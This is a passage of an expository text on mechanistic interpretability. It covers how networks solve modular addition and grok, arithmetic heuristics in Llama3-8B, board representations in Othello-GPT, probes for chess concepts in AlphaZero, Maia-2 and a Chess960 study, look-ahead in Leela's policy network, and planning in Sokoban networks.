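Other researchers soon found modular-addition networks that seemed to work differently. Some average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. For example, the average of the points at 240 and 210 degrees lies in the direction of 225 degrees, which is half the sum of the angles, 450. The researchers called adding the angles the "clock" method and averaging the points the "pizza" method, and found networks that contained both.

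McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one method. In either kind of network, a unit responds to a group of answers that are close together on one of the circles. On the circle with 30-degree steps, a unit might respond to 2, 3 and 4. On the one with 150-degree steps, the neighbours of 3 are 8 and 10, so a unit might respond to 8, 3 and 10, and only 3 is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock, and the number of circles in their trained networks fits this.

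An exception is networks with one hidden layer and a fixed coding of the input numbers, which use every possible circle, about half as many as there are numbers. Adding a layer, or letting training adjust the coding, reduces the number of circles to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also finds that clock and pizza networks are closely related, but it too covers only modular addition. The networks use the same method if it is described generally enough, but they carry it out differently.

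The networks also differ in which circles they use, apparently by chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that several possible circles compete within each unit during training. The one that happens to start out strongest and best aligned grows fastest and takes over. A single unit gives a noisy answer, but the units for each circle end up evenly spread around it, so their errors cancel when the network adds their outputs, which the paper compares to a majority vote.

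### What shortens the delay

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) gives a formula for how long grokking takes after memorisation. The delay is roughly proportional to

(1/γ) × log(S_memorised / S_general)

where S is the sum of the squared parameters in each solution and γ is the rate at which weight decay shrinks them. Doubling that rate would halve the delay. If the memorised solution were no larger than the general one, there would be no delay at all.

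Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, tested a change that should remove most of this difference in size. The change forced the activation vectors inside a transformer to keep a constant length, so the network could store information only in their direction. On the 113-number clock, the average time to generalise fell from 54,160 epochs to 2,480, and training and test accuracy rose together. Part of the original delay came from a small step size. With steps six times as large, the ordinary network generalised after 7,800 epochs and the modified one after 820.

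Changes to gradient descent can also speed up grokking. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) cites a method that makes it more than 50 times faster by amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) compares three such methods on four tasks and finds the largest gain from GrokAlign.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simplified model that groks without it. In that model, the delay also depends on the starting parameters, the strength of the pattern in the data and the number of examples relative to the size of the input.

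### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Large language models also learn to add and subtract, but their method looks much less tidy. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on questions such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching to find which components mattered. They ran the model on a different question, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved its activations. They then reran the original question with one component's activations replaced by the saved ones. If this made the original answer much less likely, or the other question's answer much more likely, the component was important.

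A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the end of the question, where the middle and later layers produced the answer. When the researchers replaced the activations of all other components with their averages, the model kept 96 per cent of its original score for the right answer. In each of those later layers, about 200 units, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for the model to answer correctly.

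Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of these units to simple patterns. One unit, for example, becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others become active when the first number is even. Each unit raises the scores of many possible answers, and the right answer scores highest because many units raise its score at once.

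Turning off all the units for one pattern lowered accuracy on questions that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from a starting level of 95 per cent. Accuracy on other questions fell less. Accuracy on the matching questions did not fall further because other patterns still supported the right answer. In another of the models, Pythia-6.9B, turning off the 25 units per layer that best matched a question reduced accuracy to almost zero.

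Llama3-8B's method resembles the modular-addition network's more than the labels "heuristic" and "procedure" suggest, since both combine many units that each narrow down the answer. The modular-addition network's units cover the cases more reliably, because they are spread so evenly that their errors cancel for every pair of numbers. In Llama3-8B, a unit that should respond whenever the first number is even may miss some even numbers. Questions that Llama3-8B got wrong matched more heuristics on average than those it got right, but the matching units supported the right answer slightly less.

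The 96 per cent figure comes only from questions that the models answered correctly. These models also treat each number up to a limit (1,000 in Llama3-8B) as one token. A model that uses one token per digit could learn column addition more easily, so its method might be different.

### Othello-GPT

Othello is played on an 8-by-8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Each disc a player places must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Because one move can change many discs, a list of moves does not directly show what the board looks like.

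Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far, without giving it the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To test whether it had memorised games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was almost as low, at 0.02 per cent.

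They then looked for the board in the network's activations. A flexible probe read the contents of each square with an error rate of 1.7 per cent at the best layer. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe got about 26 per cent of squares wrong, so the probe was not just working out the board by itself. Simpler probes, limited to weighted sums, failed at first because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes how later researchers got above 99 per cent accuracy with such probes by training them to identify which discs belonged to the player about to move.

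A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, then checked the network's next prediction. The prediction changed to fit the altered board, so the internal board helps determine the network's output. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found similar board features in seven language models trained on Othello.

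Later work found that the network, which has a complete internal board, applies a large collection of local Othello rules. A programmer would more likely write a single procedure that covers every square and direction. One unit, for example, responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it updates the stored owner of B4, C4 and D4. Other units do the same job elsewhere on the board.

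Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to each unit's activity. In one of the later layers, the fitted rules accounted for most of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 units. Replacing the rule-like units with their fitted rules left the network's predictions largely intact, while removing the units made the predictions much worse.

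They also turned off the units for one way of making a move legal, such as trapping discs along a particular diagonal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of cases. When the same move was legal for a different reason, this happened in only 8 per cent of cases. The units therefore do what their rules describe, but in most cases something else kept the probability from falling that far. About half the units in the layer had no short rule. Other researchers have found parts of the network that track changes of ownership in a less local way.

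Othello-GPT is strong evidence that a network can combine an accurate internal representation of the board with rules of thumb for updating and using it. It provides little evidence about strategy, because it was trained to predict random legal moves, good or bad.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A network can also predict very accurately without learning the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions of planets orbiting a sun, using 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

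The simulations followed Newton's law of gravitation, F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To test whether the network had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the force on a planet. They reasoned that a network that already represented the relevant quantities should learn this from a few examples. When they gave it 1 per cent of the true forces for our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

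They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

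That comparison may have been unfair, because the network had to infer the masses from the orbits. A planet's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass, so m₁ cancels out, leaving G·m₂/r². A light planet and a heavy one can therefore follow almost the same orbit while the forces on them differ greatly. The simulations also left out the planets' pull on one another, which could have revealed their masses. If the network could not infer the masses, a search for a formula containing them might well produce nonsense. This explains the poor results for our own solar system less easily, because each planet's mass stays the same throughout its orbit, and the direction of the force depends only on the positions.

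Another objection is that a network may contain information that a small amount of further training does not bring out. Probes can read the board almost perfectly from networks trained on Othello, but Vafa and colleagues found that such networks, too, made little use of it when learning new tasks. When different move sequences led to the same board, their transformer's answers were no more consistent than those of a transformer that had never seen a game (0.70 against 0.71, out of 1). It was also worse at giving different answers for different boards (0.62 against 0.84). This test measures how readily a network uses the board for something new, so a network can do poorly on it even when probes show that the information is there.

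The Othello networks often treated two boards as equivalent if they allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to write out the full board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Its original task had required only the legal moves. Predicting orbits may not require the law of gravity either, since Kepler accurately described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

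### What determines the kind of solution

The variety of the training data is one influence. Li and colleagues also trained Othello-GPT on about 112,000 championship games. It predicted an illegal move 5.17 per cent of the time, and the best probe misread 9.4 per cent of squares. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a finding that a network trained on championship games may accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board, which suggests it partly memorised common sequences. Random games are more varied than championship games, but there were also almost 180 times as many of them, so the comparison does not separate variety from quantity.

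Earlier studies found that more data can shorten the wait for generalisation in modular addition, according to *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026). Nanda and colleagues found that with enough examples the delay disappeared, and training and test loss fell together. But a network trained on a large and varied dataset may still fail to learn a general law, as happened with the 10 million simulated sequences of orbits.

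Model size affects how quickly a network memorises and how quickly it finds a general solution. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking, or delayed generalisation, as a race between the two. The range of model sizes that reliably grokked narrowed as the clock got larger. On clocks with 193, 197 and 199 numbers, no size tested grokked in all ten runs.

The length of training can change how a network appears to work. After 5,000 epochs, Nanda and colleagues' network answered the training examples perfectly but did poorly on the test examples, so anyone who stopped training then might have concluded that it could only memorise. Longer training does not always replace one kind of solution with another, though. In Pythia-6.9B, heuristics already explained most of the arithmetic at 23,000 training steps, the earliest stage at which the model did it well, and they still did at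 143,000 steps.

The architecture also has to suit the task. Vafa and colleagues point to an earlier network that did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbits, after its designers had built his laws of motion into it. Yildirim found that the change that made modular addition so much faster hindered another task, combining two rearrangements of five objects. In this task, unlike in addition, the order of combination affects the result, and networks that solve it do not usually represent it with circles. The ordinary transformer generalised in eight of ten runs. The modified one learned every training example in all ten, but its test accuracy stayed close to chance for the full 100,000 epochs.

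## Human chess concepts inside trained networks

Nanda and colleagues worked out the full method that a small network uses for modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Chess networks are far larger, so researchers often start with a concept that players use, such as king safety or a knight fork, and check whether the network's activations contain it.

### How a linear probe works

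A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations in one layer. Suppose researchers want to know whether a layer contains the fact that the player to move can capture the enemy queen. They run thousands of positions through the network, save the activations, and use a short program to label each position yes or no. They then adjust the probe's weights until its answers fit the labels. With only two activations, a₁ and a₂, the result might be:

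score = 2a₁ − a₂ − 0.5

If the activations are 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 1.1, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns into a probability of 0.75. If they are 0.1 and 0.6, the score is −0.9 and the probability is 0.29. The probe classifies the first position as a yes and the second as a no. The researchers then test the probe on new positions, and they keep the network the same throughout.

Researchers use a simple probe, a weighted sum, because it can do little more than read what the layer has already computed. A more powerful probe might work out the answer itself from the positions of the pieces.

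As with Othello-GPT, a high probe score doesn't show that the network uses the information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count objects. In its last layers, probes could read the count with over 90 per cent accuracy from the activations for parts of the image that contained an object. But replacing those activations with ones from another image did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly, yet replacing the activations did change the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports only a weak overlap between the features that a probe weights most and those that affect a model's output.

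In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found that the chess network Maia-2 contains information that often has little effect on its moves. Maia-2 predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. They selected positions where it predicts a blunder at the lowest rating setting and the best move at higher ones. Probes read 172 concepts from its activations, such as a threat to a particular piece, with about 96 per cent accuracy on average, which hardly varied with the rating setting. At low settings, Maia-2 therefore often predicts a move that ignores a threat, even though its activations contain information about that threat.

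Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last step, which turns activations into moves, separately for each of 71 concepts. On new positions, this raised the share of best moves at the lowest settings from 14 to 83 per cent. The activations therefore already contained enough information for a better move, even though the original network did not choose it.

### What AlphaZero learned, and when

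AlphaZero is useful to probe because it was not trained on human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) probed its network without search. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, was one of the researchers.

Many of the concepts came from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, including material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and the total score. The researchers added 116 of their own, such as forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers, using positions from 100,000 human games, and repeated this at many points during a training run of a million steps. For comparison, they also trained probes on the network's raw input and on the activations of an untrained network.

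Many concepts were hard to read from either of these. Many of the probes' scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, scores typically increased through the early layers and levelled off after about layer 10. The longer 2021 version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that from 64,000 steps on, a probe after layer 10 could account for more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's total score. Scores for whether the opponent threatened immediate checkmate kept rising throughout the network, which is a first hint of look-ahead.

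The layer at which a concept appears depends partly on the architecture. AlphaZero's network, like Leela's earlier ones, passes information between neighbouring squares, so distant captures become readable in later layers than close ones. The location of a computation can also shift within a single network. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed attention heads one at a time from Maia-3, a newer network that also imitates players of a chosen rating. When Litman raised the rating setting from 700 to 2500, the heads that mattered for a knight fork of king and queen were on average 0.88 layers deeper in the eight-layer network.

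McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from a weighted combination of six Stockfish concepts. Material and space began to help the prediction at 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility did so only after 8,000 steps, and became important from about 32,000. In a separate test that used only the numbers of pieces, the weights approached the usual piece values after 128,000 steps. These regressions come closer to showing what the network uses, but they still show only correlation.

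Kramnik's assessment fits this order. Before seeing the other results, he compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely and lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000 steps, which evaluated it well. He thought the main later improvement was in king safety.

The probes did poorly on some concepts, many of them about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The researchers suspect that the design of their probes was part of the reason. Each layer has 16,384 activations, and to prevent overfitting, training penalised probes that used many of them. Such a probe can miss information that the network spreads across many squares, and the network may spread information about pawns this way because there are usually more pawns than other pieces.

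Scores for threats, material and imbalance (Stockfish's adjustment for particular combinations of pieces) peaked in an early layer of the trained network and then fell sharply. Later layers may discard these quantities after using them, or store them in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

Some of the probe's errors reflected differences between the engines. In the 12 positions where the probe most overrated White compared with Stockfish's total score, Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish's evaluation function can leave such captures to quiescence search. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

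A second training run produced very similar concept scores, but networks from different runs did not always give the same moves the highest probability. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies that many strong players consider equally good. In two of four training runs, the network gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent. In the other two, it gave the other reply nearly as much.

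### Looking for concepts that people lack

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already labelled. When McGrath and colleagues looked for patterns in AlphaZero's activations without using labels, they could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) searches for concepts that appear in AlphaZero's play but not in human play, and tests whether grandmasters can learn them.

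They represented each concept as a list of weights, v, much like those of a probe, but used AlphaZero's search in place of human labels. In each position, the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. The researchers looked for weights, most of them zero, that satisfy

v · z(preferred line, step t) ≥ v · z(rejected line, step t)

at every step t. Here z stands for the activations, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If v gives a positive weight to a single activation, that activation must be at least as high at every step of the preferred line. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, disagreed about the best move, so that they would find concepts learned late in training.

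This produced many vectors, some of which described familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. For each vector, the researchers collected positions that fitted it. They then selected an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of those positions. They trained this earlier version on some of the positions, tested it on the rest, and compared the improvement with the effect of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

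The second filter tested novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's activations, first on positions from its own games and then on positions from human games. They kept a vector only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original set.

A concept passes the novelty filter if it fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits recorded human games. Some players may already have had the idea, and Schut and colleagues accept that parts of the concepts are familiar. In one example, AlphaZero uses a well-known trick, moving a bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn move to h6 and then retreating the bishop. The unusual part is a later queen sacrifice for long-term advantage, which works only because the pawn on h6 has weakened Black's king.

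The 2023 preprint of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* also reports a test of whether such vectors affect AlphaZero's moves. The researchers found vectors for known strategic themes and shifted the network's activations slightly towards them, after which the network solved more puzzles on those themes. Unlike a probe score, this result is evidence that the vectors can influence the choice of move, although the test used human concepts rather than the newly discovered ones.

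### The study with four grandmasters

The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the new concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's preferred lines. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues report the scores without saying which player achieved which:

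| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, and almost half of the total gain came from one of them. If practice had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would improve in about one study in 16.

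Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant, but that error is too small to fit their counts. Even if the changes were as similar as the counts allow, the standard error would be about 0.32. The gain would still be more than twice that, but this calculation treats the 13 concepts as independent even though all the results came from the same four people.

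The study also lacked a control group, such as grandmasters who practised on AlphaZero's moves from unrelated positions. The researchers did make this comparison when they taught the concepts to earlier versions of AlphaZero. The grandmasters may have learned only to expect surprising, slow moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with such experienced players. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since the researchers divided a small number of puzzles at random.

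The results are reasonable evidence that these four players agreed with AlphaZero more often after studying its lines. They cannot show how much of the improvement came from the particular concepts, or whether it would last or help in real games. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

### Strategic concepts in Chess960

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested whether probes for human concepts still work when the starting pieces are shuffled. They probed the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues, which plays without search, for six strategic concepts. They took standard chess positions from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 positions sorted by theme. For comparison, experts rated above 2200 labelled 240 positions from Chess960 games, 40 for each concept. Chess960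 shuffles the starting pieces, so memorised openings are of little use.

The researchers trained probes on standard positions, then tested them on other standard positions and on the Chess960 set. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. The two more accurate kinds of probe gave these results:

| Concept | Sparse vector: standard | Sparse vector: Chess960 | Logistic regression: standard | Logistic regression: Chess960 |
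|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |

A third kind, a small neural network, scored 57 to 67 per cent on standard positions and 52 to 59 per cent on Chess960. Across all 18 comparisons, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, averaging 7.6. Only four drops exceeded 10 points, although Lomasov and colleagues describe the fall as 10 to 20 per cent.

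They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts. The network does play Chess960 worse than standard chess, but the drop in the probes' accuracy could have other causes.

The probes had learned only from standard positions. If knight outposts in those positions usually occur when the king has castled, a probe might give weight to activations that represent the king's position. It would then make more mistakes in Chess960 even if the network represented outposts equally well in both games.

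New probes trained only on Chess960 positions could help separate these explanations, but 240 positions are very few for probes with 1,024 or more input activations. When Lomasov and colleagues tried this, the new probes did better than those trained on standard chess in nine of 18 comparisons and worse in the other nine.

The small test set also makes the individual figures uncertain. An accuracy of 75 per cent on 40 positions has a standard error of about 7 points, almost as large as the average drop. Including positions without the concept would reduce this error somewhat. Some of the drop is probably real, since accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons. But part of it could come from differences in how people chose and labelled the two sets.

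Accuracy also fell in later layers. Lomasov and colleagues tested layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18. Logistic regression probes scored roughly 70 to 85 per cent at layers 2 and 5, and 50 to 65 per cent at layer 15. They interpret this as a shift from human concepts to "alien" ones. They did not test probes on the raw input, so it is unclear how much of the early accuracy depends on the network's computation.

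The later layers may also contain the concepts in another form. The two more accurate kinds of probe read only one of the network's 79 tokens, the one it uses to produce its answer, so they would miss a concept stored in the other tokens. The third kind reads every token but mixes them in the same proportions for each activation, which could hide a concept tied to particular squares.

AlphaZero's late layers do contain strategic themes from the same test suite. In the 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues report that their vectors for these layers separated positions with a given theme from those without it with 90 to 92 per cent accuracy. These figures are not directly comparable because the network and the measure of accuracy were different, but they show that human concepts can remain readable close to a strong chess network's output.

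## Look-ahead computed inside a network, and when its result is overruled

Look-ahead in chess concerns future moves, unlike a fork or an exposed king, which is already on the board. Researchers combine probes with activation patching and ablation to find out whether a network uses information about those future moves.

### Patching and ablation on one puzzle

In Jenner and colleagues' main example, White has only one winning move, knight to g6. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Without the rook move, White would just lose the knight.

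For activation patching, they made a second version of the position with a small change on h6 that meant the knight move was no longer good. They then ran Leela's policy network on the original position, but replaced the activations of one square at a time, layer by layer, with those from the altered position. If the probability of the knight move fell sharply, the square held information the network needed at that stage.

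In an early layer, the most important square was h6, where the two positions differed. In the middle layers, h4 became important, although the rook would not reach it until two moves later. In the late layers, the important square was g6, the knight's destination, which the network uses to compute the score for the knight move.

Ablation can test a narrower question, such as whether information travels from h4 to g6. The researchers set one attention head's weight for this pair of squares to zero. If the knight move then becomes much less likely, that route was important.

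### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

Jenner and colleagues repeated these tests on 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000 on Lichess. They used a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, to remove the easy ones. In the remaining puzzles, this network gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of at most 10 per cent, while the full network gave each of them at least 50 per cent. They also kept only puzzles in which the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so that the line was close to forced.

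The weak network also helped to choose the altered positions. For each puzzle, a program tried a few hundred small changes, such as adding or removing a pawn. It kept changes that made the full network stop choosing the right move but hardly affected the weak network. This excluded obvious changes, such as placing an enemy pawn where it could capture the piece that was about to move.

The researchers measured each effect in log-odds, which for a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). At layer 10, patching the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, they patched the most important square in each puzzle other than the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves. This lowered the log-odds by only 0.55, enough to reduce a probability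 of 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

They then looked for how this information reaches the first move. One attention head, number 12 in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, its highest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Zeroing this weight, one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

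Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads that mostly connect squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of its destination square, except back to the square the rook came from. In the example, this should stop the network from detecting that a rook on h4 gives checkmate. On puzzles with lines longer than three moves, blocking the heads for the type of piece that makes the third move lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases. Blocking the heads for other types of piece had little effect.

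Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's destination from the network's activations, given the first move's destination. It was right 92 per cent of the time using activations from after layer 12. The same kind of probe was right only 15 per cent of the time on a network with random parameters, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

The selection of puzzles limits how widely these figures apply. Each puzzle has a single best line that the network solves, while many other positions have no single third move for a probe to find. Sacrifices are also overrepresented. The first two moves land on the same square in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection. When the two moves land on different squares, the effects are generally much weaker, and the single weight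 in layer 12 matters less than the rest of its head.

The results are good evidence that the network uses look-ahead in difficult tactical positions. They do not show how often it does so in ordinary games, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines.

### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied the same network on lines of up to seven moves, counting both players' moves. Probes read the destination of the fifth move less accurately than that of the third. For the seventh, accuracy was low but still above that of a random network. Patching the fifth move's destination also affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle, though the size of the effect varied widely between types.

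Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves share a destination. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's destination and the third move went elsewhere, especially if the line ended in checkmate. When the first three moves all went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Another head in the same layer was more active in lines without checkmate. The network therefore seems to have several partly specialised mechanisms, but they are not tied to a fixed number of moves. When the same pattern of captures occurred later in the line, the main head also carried information back from the fifth move.

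To test whether the network can process more than one line, Cruz collected 609 positions with two good first moves, each with a probability of around one half. Patching the third move's destination in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This is consistent with the two lines competing and each depending partly on what happens later. It doesn't show that the network examines many lines, or that it scores each one and picks the best.

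The opponent's moves are harder to explain. Probes could find information about the second and fourth moves, but patching their destination squares had little direct effect when no other move used the same square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's replies in these puzzles may be obvious.

Cruz also accepts that the experiments cannot separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might have learned that a certain sacrifice works when a rook can reach a certain file. The rook's destination would then affect the network's choice of move without any step-by-step calculation. The piece-movement heads make this less likely, because they seem to carry the consequences of a particular future move. But nobody has yet described the whole computation in Leela, though researchers have come much closer in a simpler game.

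### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Two groups of researchers studied networks of the same design, with three layers that run three times before each step. The networks keep their activations between steps, so they can continue a computation while the player moves. The networks learned by trial and error from rewards and had no search program.

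Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define planning as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and acting on them. They trained a probe on the network's activations to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Drawn on the board as arrows, these predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one level, the arrows first followed a short route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked. By altering the activations behind the arrows, the researchers could steer the player along a different path. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes from examples like the blocked route, so it is weaker than the evidence that it forms plans and follows them.

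Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on hard levels. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90 per cent of them 50 steps in advance. They then changed the activations so that the probe gave a different direction for a box, and the box moved that way in 49 per cent of cases. The network often did not follow changes that would have trapped a box. When the researchers counted a success if the change worked for any of the three other directions, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent.

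The plan gets longer and more accurate as the network runs. When the researchers held the player still for the first six steps, the success rate rose by 4.7 per cent. In levels that the network could solve only with this delay, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without the delay.

The network also learned to create such delays. It sometimes walks the player in a circle without touching a box, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing, even though every step carries a small penalty. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, when the plan is still poor. On a scale where 100 means the plan perfectly matches the later moves, it scored 51 at the start of a circle and 68 at comparable moments elsewhere. It then improved by 0.96 points a step during circles, compared with 0.60 at other times. Holding the player still for six steps removed about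 three quarters of the early circles, which is strong evidence that most of them serve to give the network more time to compute.

The same researchers tested whether the planning mechanism works on larger boards. The network had trained on 10-by-10 levels with four boxes, and its final stage accepted only that size. They replaced this stage with probes that read the next step from the earlier layers, without retraining those layers. The modified network solved 221 of 486 levels within the original limits, 38 of 203 with one side longer than 10 squares, and 64 of 484 with both sides longer. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of those in training. It also solved simple zigzag corridors on boards up to 15 by 15, but failed on boards of 16 by 16 and larger, however much extra time it had.

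The planning mechanism therefore also works on larger boards, but not reliably. The replacement stage causes some of the failures, since it often produced a different step from the original one even on boards of the usual size.

### How the network extends a path

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces this plan to particular activations. The network stores many numbers for each square, and some have a simple meaning, such as "a box on this square will go right". The researchers call a set of such numbers, one for each square, a path channel.

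Suppose a target lies three squares to the right of a box, with nothing in between. The network first raises the "right" number on the box's square and on the square just before the target. It then extends the path from both ends with each pass through its layers, until the two parts meet. Other parameters let a path turn, but they are weaker, so it normally continues straight until something blocks it.

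Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The parameters that extend a path also spread them back along it, which erases a dead-end route and lets another replace it. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other and only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

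To check how much the network depends on these channels, they erased what it had stored in them from earlier steps. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels and 41.3 per cent for a random 37 of the path channels. They also made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times stronger, which allowed the network to solve a 40-by-40 level. It would have been hard to predict that this would help without knowing how the network builds its plans.

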